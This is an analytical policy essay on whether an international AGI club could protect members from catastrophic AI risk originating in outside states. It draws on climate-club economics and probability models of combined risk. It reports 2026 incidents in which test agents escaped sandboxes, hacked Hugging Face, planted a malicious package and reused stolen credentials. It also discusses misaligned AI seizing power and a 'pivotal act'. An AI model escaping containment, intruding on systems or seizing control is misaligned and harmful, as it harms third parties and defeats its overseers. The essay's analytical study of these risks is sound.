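# Catastrophic AI risk from states outside an AGI club, and the limits of excluding them

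## What an AGI club is and why it withholds benefits

An AGI (artificial general intelligence) club is a group of states that jointly develops or controls the most advanced AI and can decide who shares in its benefits. Forethought's research note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) reserves "AGI" for AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. No AGI club exists yet. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals for joint laboratories, with names such as "Multinational AGI Consortium" and "Joint AI Safety Laboratory".

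One reason to build such AI jointly is that if the United States built it alone, its adversaries would fear that it might use the AI against them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists three options for an adversary that cannot win the race: accept American dominance, strike an agreement, or threaten escalating coercion. A joint project also makes it less likely that a single leader will make a very risky decision for everyone.

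An AGI club shares its AI with states that accept its rules and withholds it from states that refuse. The states that refuse are outsiders, or non-members, and both terms cover the developers on their territory as well as their governments. The idea of withholding a benefit to persuade states to join is much older than AI. Economists developed it for other problems, above all climate change.

### Public goods, club goods and externalities

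A street lamp is a public good. It lights the pavement for everyone who walks past, whether or not they paid for it, and one person's use of the light leaves no less for others. A golf course is closer to a club good, because several people can enjoy it at once without spoiling it for each other, at least until it gets crowded, but the owner can turn away anyone who hasn't paid. An externality is an effect of one party's action on others that the party neither pays for nor gets paid for. Smoke from a neighbour's bonfire drifting over someone else's washing is a small example.

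The same distinctions apply between states. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, gives a stable climate and disease eradication as examples of global public goods, and satellite networks as an example of a club good.

Public goods invite free-riding, which means enjoying the good while leaving others to pay for it. A government can tax everyone in its country to fund a public good, but nobody can make states contribute in the same way, because a treaty binds only the states that consent to it. In *Climate Clubs*, the economist William Nordhaus (2015) blames the combination of free-riding and the need for consent for the failure of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gas emissions. He also points out that states have overcome free-riding in other areas, such as trade and military alliances, often by forming clubs.

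A successful club, on his account, meets four conditions. It has something like a public good to share. Each member benefits by more than its dues. Members can exclude or penalise non-members with fairly little harm to themselves. And the membership is stable, meaning no member wants to leave. In the world trade system, a country's dues are its own low tariffs, and the benefit is access to everyone else's markets.

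### The small coalition paradox

A climate treaty without penalties fails the exclusion condition because its signatories cannot withhold the benefits of their emissions cuts from other countries.

Nordhaus starts from a world without a climate treaty, where each country considers only the damage its emissions do at home. If damage is proportional to a country's size, the price it puts on carbon will equal its share of world output multiplied by the worldwide damage from one more tonne. Ten countries of equal size would therefore each charge a tenth of the efficient price, which counts the damage to every country. Using the actual sizes of national economies, Nordhaus arrives at about 12 percent of that price.

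If two of the ten countries act together, each counts its partner's damage alongside its own. Both raise their carbon price to two tenths of the efficient level, both are better off, and either would lose by dropping out. But the group stops growing almost at once. Each new member adds its own damages to the total, which raises the price every member must charge and moves it further from the price any of them would choose alone. A country that leaves goes back to its own low price. The remaining members then cut emissions slightly less, but still far more than they would without a treaty, and the country that left benefits from those cuts without making similar ones itself.

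A small calculation shows the temptation. Suppose there are ten countries, each unit of effort by any of them gives all ten one unit of benefit, and a country that makes x units of effort loses x²/2 units of benefit. This is the simplest case in *Participation Games and international environmental agreements* (Larry Karp and Leo Simon, 2012), applied to ten countries. A country on its own then makes one unit of effort, and each member of a coalition makes as many units as the coalition has members.

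| Size of coalition | Effort of each member | Payoff to a member | Payoff to the same country if it stays out and the others go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 50 | 81.5 |

The second country gains half a unit by joining, the third neither gains nor loses, and the fourth would lose 1.5. If all ten join, each gets 50, more than five times the 9.5 it would get if nobody cooperated. But any one of them could get 81.5 by leaving while the other nine kept cooperating.

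In Nordhaus's model, only coalitions of two or three countries hold together. Taking the lower number where there is a tie, the ten identical countries form five pairs. Each pair charges one fifth of the efficient price, so the world average is also one fifth, double what it would be with no treaty. The size of a stable coalition doesn't depend on the severity of climate damage or the number of countries. Nordhaus calls the general result the small coalition paradox: voluntary agreements on global public goods tend to stay small or demand little when non-participants go unpunished.

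Nordhaus reports that empirical models with more realistic countries reproduce the pattern found in simplified algebraic models. He also cites a review of treaties by the economist Scott Barrett, which found that very few got countries to contribute much more to a global public good than they would have anyway. Those that succeeded used penalties from outside the agreement, such as trade restrictions.

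Karp and Simon call a coalition stable if no member would gain by leaving (internal stability) and no outsider would gain by joining (external stability). In the table, the coalition of three meets both conditions, provided that an indifferent country chooses to join, while the coalition of four is not internally stable. Nordhaus holds his own proposed club to a stricter standard, which requires that no group of countries could gain by switching sides together.

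Karp and Simon also prove that, when benefits rise in proportion to effort, a stable coalition never exceeds three members if the cost of each further unit of effort climbs at a steady or increasing pace, as nearly all earlier authors had assumed. Without that assumption about costs, a stable coalition can be any size, up to and including every country.

A country deciding whether to join a coalition weighs the loss from raising its effort to the existing members' level against the gain from their all doing more once it joins. When costs rise ever more steeply, the loss soon outgrows the gain. But suppose a coalition burns gas instead of coal, and one more member would make it worthwhile for the whole group to switch to solar power. The country then knows that the group won't switch unless it joins, which can be reason enough to do so.

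Karp and Simon warn against reading their result as grounds for optimism, since costs of the right shape might be hard to bring about in practice. In the gas and solar example, small changes in the numbers make the large coalition appear or vanish. Battaglini and Harstad, in *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements*, find a different route to large coalitions. In their model, only a large coalition will commit to a long agreement, and countries value long agreements because each new round of bargaining puts their past investments in green technology at risk. A country may therefore stay in because leaving would mean losing the long agreement. The paradox should be expected to hold in most cases, but it has known exceptions.

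### Why advanced AI seems to escape the paradox

The owners of an advanced AI system can withhold many of its benefits from outsiders, unlike a climate coalition, which cannot stop non-members from benefiting from a cooler planet. A company that sells access to a model on its own servers can refuse a customer, and so can a government that controls the company. The chips that train and run such models are physical goods whose export states can forbid. Blomquist and colleagues class computing infrastructure, research money and specialised talent as excludable. They describe the Biden administration's January 2025 restrictions on technology transfer as an exclusion mechanism that could split the world into AI "haves" and "have-nots".

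A club can also put pressure on outsiders by restricting trade in products that are made with AI or contain it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes a plan by Robert Trager and colleagues for an international organisation that would certify whether states meet common standards. To keep its certificate, a state would have to restrict trade in AI products with states that lack one. The European Union already keeps AI systems that break its rules off its own market, and the review suggests that if the United States and China adopted something similar, other states would have a powerful incentive to sign. Forethought's proposal for an "Intelsat for AGI" would also shut countries that are not "in good standing" out of AI-related trade.

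All these are excludable benefits, meaning that a club can withhold them from countries that do not join. In the table, the fourth country stayed out because it gained 1.5 units more that way than by joining. It would join if members received a benefit worth more than 1.5 units that outsiders could not get. To hold all ten countries at full effort, the benefit would have to be worth at least 31.5 units to each, the difference between 81.5 and 50. The more a club asks of its members, the more valuable the withheld benefit must be. (A penalty of the same size works equally well in the arithmetic, and Nordhaus's own club relies on one, a tariff on imports from non-members.) Advanced AI is a promising candidate because its value could be very large and because excluding a customer appears to cost the club only a sale.

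Some developers, however, publish their models as open weights, so anyone can download and run them. A club cannot withhold models that outsiders have already downloaded, so the benefits of membership depend on how far the club's own models are ahead of the best open-weight ones.

### Where things stand in late 2026

The United States and China are far ahead of every other country in AI, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022 the United States has received 72 percent of the world's AI computing power and China about 10 percent. The best models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026). China has dozens of companies with competitive models, many of them open-weight, and commentators disagree about whether the gap between the two countries is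 weeks or months. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) notes that no middle power can match either country on its own. If either country declined to join a club, there would therefore be a very capable state outside it from the start.

The closest example of a joint project is European. Several countries have agreed with private companies to set up a European Future AI Lab for frontier models, with initial funding of more than €1 billion. The lab is expected to start in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. Pax Silica, a partnership around the United States, has a narrower purpose than building AI together. Ten of its members, including India, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains in November 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To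 Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). But the partnership does show signs of exclusivity. Stanciuc (2026), in *Pax Silica*, describes a draft American letter warning 35 partner states that they could not also join China's rival framework.

*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) uses "club" more loosely, applying it to the Bletchley summit on AI safety and the BRICS statement on AI governance because few states took part. Neither involves an AI model that the participants could share or withhold.

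The economics of clubs gives some reason to think that an AGI club, if one forms, could attract and keep members. It leaves open whether withholding benefits from outsiders would also protect members from what those outsiders build. A state that declines to join goes without the club's models, but it may still have chips, engineers and its own AI programme, and an accident in that programme could cause harm beyond its borders.

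## Why a club can keep benefits in but cannot keep harm out

Outside risk is the chance that AI development or use in a non-member state causes a catastrophe that also harms members. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, call a risk catastrophic if the event would kill at least 100 million people or be comparably bad. If a non-member's AI-run power grid fails and blacks out only its own cities, that is not outside risk, however badly its citizens suffer.

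Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list several ways advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. An AI system whose goals conflict with human ones could seize power. A person or a government could use an obedient system to dominate everyone else. A state could go to war to stop a rival from getting AGI first. Repeated disruptions could weaken institutions until they collapse, or people could hand so many decisions to AI systems that they can no longer take back control. Any of these could begin in a non-member state, although the club might be the one to start a war.

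### Free-riding, theft and losing a race

A free-rider takes something that members produce without contributing, while outside risk is the harm members could suffer from something a non-member produces. A climate treaty faces both problems at once, but an AGI club can prevent free-riding without reducing outside risk. It can stop a non-member from using its models, while the non-member's own laboratories carry on as before. A state with no AI programme could also free-ride without endangering anybody, by reading all the club's published safety research and contributing nothing.

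An outside state that steals the weights of the club's model, the numbers that store what the model learned in training, may become dangerous sooner than it would have on its own. But even perfect security at the club's data centres would not reduce the risk from a model that the outside state trained itself.

Losing a race also differs from outside risk, because members may lose sales, prestige and military standing to a careful non-member without any catastrophe. If the winner then uses its AI to conquer members, with catastrophic loss of life, that does count as outside risk. The distinction matters for policy because building faster might keep members from losing the race but leave them more exposed to accidents, including their own.

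### The argument in four premises

Withholding benefits will not protect members from outside risk if four things are true:

1. Some outsiders can build dangerous AI.
2. Some of those outsiders will take less care than members want.
3. The harm can cross borders.
4. Denying outsiders the club's benefits does not block the harm.

Parts of this argument predate the current proposals for a club. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described accidents and misuse as global externalities and warned that AI development in one jurisdiction would inevitably affect states elsewhere. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has proposed an international halt to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It likewise warns that one incautious project outside the agreement could cancel out the caution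 of every state inside it.

The premises establish only that some risk remains. The size of that risk depends on how many developers are outside the club and how likely each is to cause a catastrophe.

### Some outsiders can build dangerous AI

Most states cannot build a frontier model, and very few companies supply the chips needed for one. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that if the United States, China and their close allies all joined an agreement, no other country could make state-of-the-art AI chips. An outsider without a large stock of these chips could not train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

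This is a good objection when applied to small outsiders. It fails if either of the two leading powers stays out.

The barrier to outsiders may fall over time. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance drops about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost $100 million in two years and $10 million in four. An outsider becomes dangerous once it reaches the level at which a failure would be catastrophic, even if it is still behind the club. That level stays roughly the same as the club moves ahead.

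Nobody knows where that level lies, or whether costs will keep falling so fast. The MIRI team accepts that better algorithms could, in the extreme case, wipe out the club's advantage in chips, but it thinks a state with little computing power would need many years. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), however, predicts that many other developers' models, including open-source ones, will soon match the ability of OpenAI's own models to find and exploit security flaws across several computer systems. The prediction has no date and covers developers in every country, inside or outside a club.

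### Some will take less care than members want

A government that allows reckless AI development endangers its own people too, so it has a reason to be careful whether or not it belongs to a club. But that reason is weaker than members would like, because a state deciding how much to spend on AI safety may count only the deaths it would suffer at home, like the countries in Nordhaus's model that act alone on emissions. The MIRI Technical Governance Team points out a similar problem with private developers, who keep the profits if a dangerous project succeeds but do not bear the world's losses if it fails.

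Competition weakens the incentive further. Ho and colleagues observed in 2023 that opponents of AI regulation were already appealing to national competitiveness. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing as putting speed ahead of other goals to reach AGI first, and they give two reasons why it reduces safety. One is that researchers have less time to learn from each generation of systems. If racing doubles the pace of development, they have half as long before a more capable generation arrives.

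Their other reason draws on a simple model by Joe Carlsmith, in which development is safe as long as a developer's most capable system stays below the level the developer knows how to handle. Tests can indicate that the next system will cross that level, but this helps only if the developer can then stop, and stopping may mean losing the race.

A club could even increase the share of the most advanced work done by the states that care least about safety. This could happen if its rules slow members down while non-members speed up, as the MIRI team fears. But whether non-members care less about safety depends on why they stayed out. Some might refuse to join because they want to go faster, but others might distrust the members or dislike rules they had no part in writing. The premise requires only that some outsiders be careless, and it would be a mistake to assume that all of them are.

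### The harm can cross borders

Harm from an outsider's AI could reach members through loss of control, misuse by third parties or accidents in testing. The evidence is better for some of these routes than for others.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot stop it. If such a system could copy itself to computers in other countries, the country where it started would hardly matter. The MIRI Technical Governance Team thinks that a single misaligned superintelligence would put everyone alive at risk. No AI system has caused anything like this, so the case for this risk rests on reasoning about future systems. A reader who rejects that reasoning can still accept the rest of the argument.

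In misuse, the AI does what its user asks and the user intends harm, though the developer may not. Ho and colleagues noted in 2023 that existing systems could already reinvent dangerous chemicals, and warned that malicious actors could use such scientific abilities to make weapons for use anywhere. A pathogen designed with a non-member state's model could reach member states through ordinary travel, even if the model never left the country.

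The best current evidence of misuse comes from computer crime. In a November 2026 blog post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers combine automated hacking software with cheap, capable open models or with model access from illegal resellers. The most prominent of these programs, Artex, was reportedly used in a breach at the European Commission in October. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. Authorities in London, Brussels and Washington are therefore all dealing with Artex.

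This harm crossed borders, but it was nowhere near a catastrophe. The NCSC found that the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw.

A club's own models can contribute to outside risk once people in non-member states get hold of them, and the evidence does not point mainly at outsiders. The NCSC did not identify the countries whose models the attackers used, and illegal resellers may well be selling access to American ones. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) cites a specialist who said in July that hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT, because open-source models take more expertise and computing power.

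Accidents in testing can cause harm without a malicious user. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The AI agents turned an internal server for software packages into a message board, and then into a route to the internet. No human directed them to attack anyone, but while looking for answers to their test, they used previously unknown flaws to break into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained limited private data. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, eight days after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's machines.

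The disclosure led another developer, Anthropic, to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three cases of its Claude models breaking into real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with the contractor that ran the test environment.

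In one case Claude uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. In another case a model scanned roughly 9,000 targets before it broke into a company's application, and stopped when it concluded the target was real. Anthropic regards these incidents as mainly an operational failure because the models did not have to break out of anything, whereas OpenAI describes the behaviour of its models, which did have to break out, as misaligned.

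Google and Meta had similar incidents. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from all four companies reached real systems during tests over the summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. The incidents show that AI can do damage far from the laboratory testing it. All four companies are American, and most proposals for a club would include the United States, so the incidents do not show that outsiders are more accident-prone than members.

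They also leave open whether any of the damage crossed a national border. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies and has asked, among other things, whether the agents hit any organisations based in the EU. But the agents travelled over the public internet, which would not have confined them to one country.

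A similar accident in a secretive state might be harder to learn about. Anthropic found its cases only by reviewing old records, and the two victims it had managed to contact had noticed nothing. If a state outside the club did not look, or looked and kept quiet, members might first learn of a failure when it harmed them.

None of these incidents came close to causing 100 million deaths. They support the claim that harm can cross borders, but whether that harm could be catastrophic depends on what more capable systems will be able to do, above all in biology.

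### Denying benefits does not block the harm

A state that cannot use the club's models can still train and release its own, and those models can harm the club's members.

Benefits that are also inputs to AI development are a partial exception. Chips are the main example, since withholding them can also slow an outsider's AI programme. But losing access to a finished medical or office model may hurt the outsider's economy a good deal without making its laboratories any safer.

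A defender of the club might reply that members can protect themselves with good defences, and computer security gives some support for this. The software that the NCSC described is noisy and therefore easy to detect, at least until someone builds a stealthier version. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said that AI now lets people find and fix flaws faster than ever (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand flaws in the previous month.

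Outsiders' models can also help defenders. The NCSC judged in an earlier assessment that capable open-source models make it easier to build tools for both attackers and defenders. Hugging Face used a Chinese model, running on its own machines, to counter the July breach, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026).

For now, though, the NCSC expects attackers to gain more. Its chief technology officer for architecture, David Chismon, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, because autonomous defences are not mature enough to rely on. As Martin noted, nobody had then seen a rise in attacks to match the surge in newly discovered flaws, but the NCSC reported such a rise two months later.

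Success in computer security might not carry over to other fields. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei suggests that severe biological risks may be much harder to manage than cyber risks, because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders and the damage could be far greater. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, while a vaccine takes much longer to develop, make and give to people.

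A large lead over outside states would protect club members less against accidents than against deliberate attacks. Amodei thinks a nation with powerful AI facing one that is three years behind could be like Second World War marines facing medieval swordsmen. A lead of that size might deter or defeat an attack, but the weaker state could still start an epidemic by mistake, and the disease could still spread to members.

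A lead does give the club time. If members reach a dangerous level of capability two years before anyone else, they have two years to study the danger and prepare for an outsider's failure. That time is valuable as long as they use it to prepare and not just to stay ahead.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any developer could keep a large lead for long. Competitors can copy a model's abilities by training on its answers, or they can steal the model. AI companies' security is at about level two or three on a five-level scale, where level five would keep out a determined and well-funded state. A state that fears falling hopelessly behind may also sabotage or attack the leader. Defences and a lead can both reduce outside risk, perhaps by a lot, but members have to build them separately, because refusing to share the club's benefits doesn't create either one.

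### Some hard cases

A company in a non-member state might train a dangerous model on chips it rents remotely from a data centre in a member state. This counts as outside risk because the club's rules don't bind the people who decide how much care to take. In this case, though, the member state can block the harm by cutting off access to the chips. The MIRI Technical Governance Team would require members to gather their AI chips into monitored clusters and check what the chips are running, partly to catch this kind of remote use.

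When a firm relocates from a member state to a non-member state, its projects become a source of outside risk, even if its staff and plans stay the same. The danger to the world may not have changed, but members can no longer regulate those projects directly. If the firm left to escape the club's safety rules, those rules produced some of the outside risk.

Individual researchers can move too. The MIRI team points out that few people know how to advance frontier AI, so even a handful of departures could help an outsider a great deal. A member government might also secretly send work abroad to avoid inspection. The team's proposed agreement would address this by binding members' people and firms abroad as well as at home. A member's citizens could not fund, teach or carry out banned research anywhere, so a researcher who moved outside the club would still be partly under its law.

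The third case is a careful outsider, a state that has its own advanced programme and strict safety rules but declines to join. It may pose little risk, and less than a careless member does. Membership is a legal status, and it indicates safety only to the extent that the club's rules are sound and its members follow them.

Even a careful outsider can cost members money, because they can't be sure it is careful without monitoring it. The MIRI team notes that monitoring harmless non-members is expensive, especially at the start, when there are many states to watch and few members to share the cost. An outsider that opened its laboratories to inspectors would remove much of that cost without joining.

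### The club as a risk to outsiders

Non-members cannot keep harm out either. They can refuse to buy the club's models or adopt its rules, but an accident in one of its laboratories could still affect them. The summer's incidents all began with American developers, which would give an official in a non-member state good reason to worry about the club. Martin notes that China's top intelligence official is among those who have voiced concern about what frontier AI could do in cyber operations.

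Outsiders also have to consider deliberate use of AI by club members. Amodei, in the most prominent recent case for a club, is open about the power it would give its members. He imagines AI as a country of 100 million geniuses in a data centre, with 10 million assigned to military strategy, 10 million to making drones, 10 million to weapons research, and so on. He concludes that AI will probably become the main source of any nation's military and economic power. Because AI could also make repression much more effective and perhaps permanent, he argues that the world's most powerful nations should be democracies, or at least that there should be strong protections against AI-driven repression.

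Amodei therefore proposes a global coalition of democracies. Members would freely share chips and chip-making equipment and work together to deny them to adversaries. They would coordinate their rules on biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, and help each other track terrorists who try to build weapons with AI. They would spread AI's economic benefits, for example by aligning their systems for approving new drugs, and defend each other against adversaries' AI. Each would have to reject AI-powered repression at home. Members would stay sovereign and would not build AGI in a single joint project, so the coalition is looser than some proposed clubs, but it relies on the same kind of exclusion.

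The coalition would start with democracies that already agree with each other and admit others as they became willing to meet its standards. Membership would grow more attractive over time. Ideally the whole world would join. If it didn't, Amodei argues, the democracies would still be in the strongest position to contain and outcompete the repressive states that remained outside.

Amodei's plan combines withholding benefits with supply controls, mutual defence and a growing membership, and he doesn't claim that withholding benefits alone would stop an outsider from doing harm. But a state that expects to be the one with swords will view his comparison of marines and swordsmen very differently. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if states believe AGI would let its owner dominate everyone else, they have an incentive to go to war to prevent a rival from getting it, particularly when the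 rival cannot credibly promise not to use it that way. A coalition that set out to contain and outcompete its adversaries would find it hard to make that promise credible.

Jordan Ryan replied to Amodei's essay within days in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (2026). Ryan welcomes the call for binding domestic regulation but objects to the international half of the plan, because the risks Amodei describes cross the coalition's boundary. A biological weapon made with AI would threaten people whatever their government's alliances, and a catastrophic loss of control would harm members too.

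Ryan adds that a closed coalition would struggle to achieve verification and legitimacy, which any serious system for managing these risks needs. Verification requires inspectors to see what is happening where the danger is, including in states the members don't trust. Legitimacy matters because states are more likely to obey rules they helped to write. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the inspection system of the International Atomic Energy Agency were designed for rivals as well as friends. Ryan wants the United Nations General Assembly to begin work on verifying frontier AI before the next major leap in capability, and would give a body broader than any single coalition the power to certify or restrict the most dangerous systems.

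Ryan is right about where the harm could go, but a broader body wouldn't necessarily control it better. Ryan concedes that verification in biology and computing has always been difficult, and recalls that negotiations on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001, after a decade of work, when the United States rejected the draft. Ryan sees this as a reason to start early. It also shows that a treaty with wide membership can still leave countries unable to check on each other.

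Amodei and Ryan both want every state to take part eventually. Amodei would start with a group that can act quickly and then enlarge it, while Ryan would design for broad participation from the start. A small coalition can probably agree on strict rules sooner, but until it grows, those rules don't bind the outside states whose accidents its members fear.

Ryan also points out that developing countries appear in Amodei's essay only as recipients of benefits. Many have weak cyber defences and health systems with little spare capacity. Most cannot build frontier AI, so they add very little to the danger, yet they could suffer from a failure in the club or in a powerful state outside it.

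## How the total risk depends on developers outside the club

A member of an AGI club could suffer from a failure in the club's own laboratories or in those of any capable developer outside it. To combine these risks, let p be the probability that the club's AI causes a catastrophe over a fixed period, such as ten years, and let q₁, q₂ and so on be the corresponding probabilities for each outside developer.

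It is easiest to start with the chance that nothing goes wrong. The club avoids causing a catastrophe with probability 1 − p, and each outsider with probability 1 minus its own q. Suppose the failures are independent, meaning that a failure at one developer makes a failure at another neither more nor less likely. The chance that everyone avoids catastrophe is then the product of these numbers, and the chance P of at least one catastrophe is whatever remains:

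P = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…

If a club has a 1 percent risk of catastrophe and three outsiders have a 5 percent risk each, the chance of getting through the period safely is 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 84.9 percent. That leaves a 15.1 percent chance of catastrophe. The 1 and 5 percent figures are invented to illustrate the formula.

| Change from the starting case | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
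|---|---|
| None | 15.1% |
| The club cuts its own risk to zero | 14.3% |
| One outsider comes down to 1% | 11.5% |
| All three outsiders come down to 1% | 3.9% |
| The club's own risk rises to 10% | 22.8% |

Perfect caution inside the club lowers the total risk by less than one percentage point, while bringing a single outsider down to the club's level lowers it by about four times as much. The outsider makes more difference because it has more risk to remove, not because its accidents are worse. The club has only one percentage point left to remove, and each point adds roughly the same amount to the total wherever it comes from.

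As the last row of the table shows, the total risk would rise by nearly eight percentage points if the club let its own risk rise to 10 percent, so the club's caution still matters. But that caution cannot bring the total below 14.3 percent, the outsiders' combined risk. With ten such outsiders instead of three, the minimum would be 40 percent.

The risk from each developer combines the risks of several different catastrophes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the AI catastrophes they describe rest on different assumptions, so rejecting one gives little reason to reject the others. Five independent risks of 1 percent combine to 4.9 percent, so an outsider could pose a risk of about 5 percent even if no single scenario is likely. They also point out that some of these catastrophes could happen long after the first AGI appears. A club that builds AGI safely therefore still faces the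 risk from outsiders who build it later.

Some dangers can't be attributed to a single developer. For instance, a war to stop a rival from getting AGI depends on at least two states, and the formula leaves it out unless it includes a separate term for that risk.

### When failures share a cause

The assumption of independence is hard to believe, because developers use similar methods, hire from the same pool of researchers and copy each other's results. If a popular way of training models makes them deceptive, it may do so in several countries at once. A near-disaster in one country could also lower the risk from others by frightening them into stopping.

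However the developers' risks are related, P is at least as large as the largest single risk, because that developer's failure alone is enough to cause a catastrophe. P is at most the sum of all the risks, because the sum includes every possible catastrophe and double-counts those in which more than one developer fails. In the example, the limits are 5 percent and 16 percent. If the risks are independent, P is 15.1 percent, which is close to the upper limit because two developers rarely both fail when each risk is small.

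If the risks share a cause, the total can be well below that. Suppose alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend, has a 10 percent chance of being very hard. If it is hard, each outsider has a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and the club has a 10 percent chance. If it is easy, nobody causes one. Averaged over both possibilities, the club's risk is still 1 percent and each outsider's is still 5 percent, but P falls to 8.9 percent.

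The shared cause also changes how much the club gains by making outsiders safer. Reducing one outsider's risk to 1 percent now lowers the total risk by 0.9 points, compared with 3.6 points when the risks were independent, because in the bad case the other two will probably fail anyway. Doing the same for the second outsider lowers the total by a further 1.6 points, and for the third by 2.9, so the club gets most of the reduction only if it wins over more than one outsider.

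At the extreme, the outsiders would all have catastrophes in exactly the same circumstances, and the club would have one only in those circumstances. P would then be 5 percent, and it would stay there until every outsider became careful.

### Dykes, sums and best shots

Economists have studied this extreme as the weakest-link problem. In 1983 Jack Hirshleifer extended the standard theory of public goods, in which everyone's contributions add up, to cover two other cases. His example of the weakest-link case, as Arce and Sandler (2001) recount in *Transnational public goods*, was a circular island protected by a dyke. The sea comes in at the lowest stretch, so whoever builds least sets the level of safety for everybody. Nobody gains by building higher than that, so the islanders end up matching each other's efforts. In the best-shot case, the largest single effort decides the outcome, as when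 one laboratory makes a discovery that everyone can use. One party then does the work and the rest free-ride.

The two limits on P correspond to two of Hirshleifer's cases. If P equals the sum of the risks, safety is a summation good, like the emissions cuts in Nordhaus's climate model. If P equals the largest single risk, safety is a weakest-link good, because it depends only on the least careful developer. AI risk falls somewhere between these cases, and it is closer to the weakest-link case the more the developers' failures share a cause.

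The dyke analogy is inexact because the club can lower the total risk by improving alone, whereas raising one section of the island's dyke while the other three stayed low would keep out no water. If the club and all three outsiders each had an independent risk of 5 percent, P would be 18.5 percent. If only the club then reduced its risk, to 1 percent, P would fall to 15.1 percent.

Arce and Sandler think the strict versions are uncommon in international affairs, and they define a softer one. In a weaker-link problem, the smallest contribution has the largest effect but the others still count. They include pest eradication and computer virus protection among these problems. In one of their examples, two players each get a benefit of 2 when one has contributed a single unit and the other nothing. The benefit rises to 3 if the contributor adds a second unit, but to 4 if the other player contributes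 a first unit instead.

The probability formula also describes a weaker-link problem, but only slightly. Reducing an outsider's risk by one point lowers P by 0.89 points, compared with 0.86 for the club. In practice the gap is probably wider, because a careless developer may still have easy precautions left to take that a careful one has already taken. The distinction also matters for whether coalitions hold together. *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology* (Caparrós and Finus, 2016) shows that, with the right payments between members, even a coalition of every country can hold together to provide a weakest-link good.

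Parts of AI safety look like a best-shot problem. If one laboratory found a reliable way to align advanced systems and published it, every developer's risk could fall at once. Arce and Sandler mention the Salk and Sabin polio vaccines as a less strict example, in which the second-best effort also did some good. But developers would still have to adopt the published technique, and the outsider that needs it most might ignore it if it slows training.

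In a more drastic best-shot plan, the leading developer would use its AI to remove the danger from everyone else's. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, attributes something like this to Anthropic. CA23 thinks the company means to race to the most capable AI it believes it can control, use its lead to do alignment research, and then gamble on a "pivotal act", a single step drastic enough to change the whole situation. This is a critic's interpretation of the company's behaviour, not a published plan. CA23 considers the strategy deeply flawed, partly because Anthropic's lead may be less than a month.

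AI developers also compete with each other, which none of Hirshleifer's cases captures. The islanders want nothing from each other except a good dyke, whereas an AI developer outside the club may cut its own safety work because it fears what the club will do with a lead.

### Racing and the size of the lead

The best-known early model of this problem is *Racing to the Precipice*, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman wrote in 2013 and published in a journal in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner avoids disaster, it gets a payoff of 1, and each losing team gets 1 minus its "enmity", which measures how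 much it minds losing to that rival. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0.

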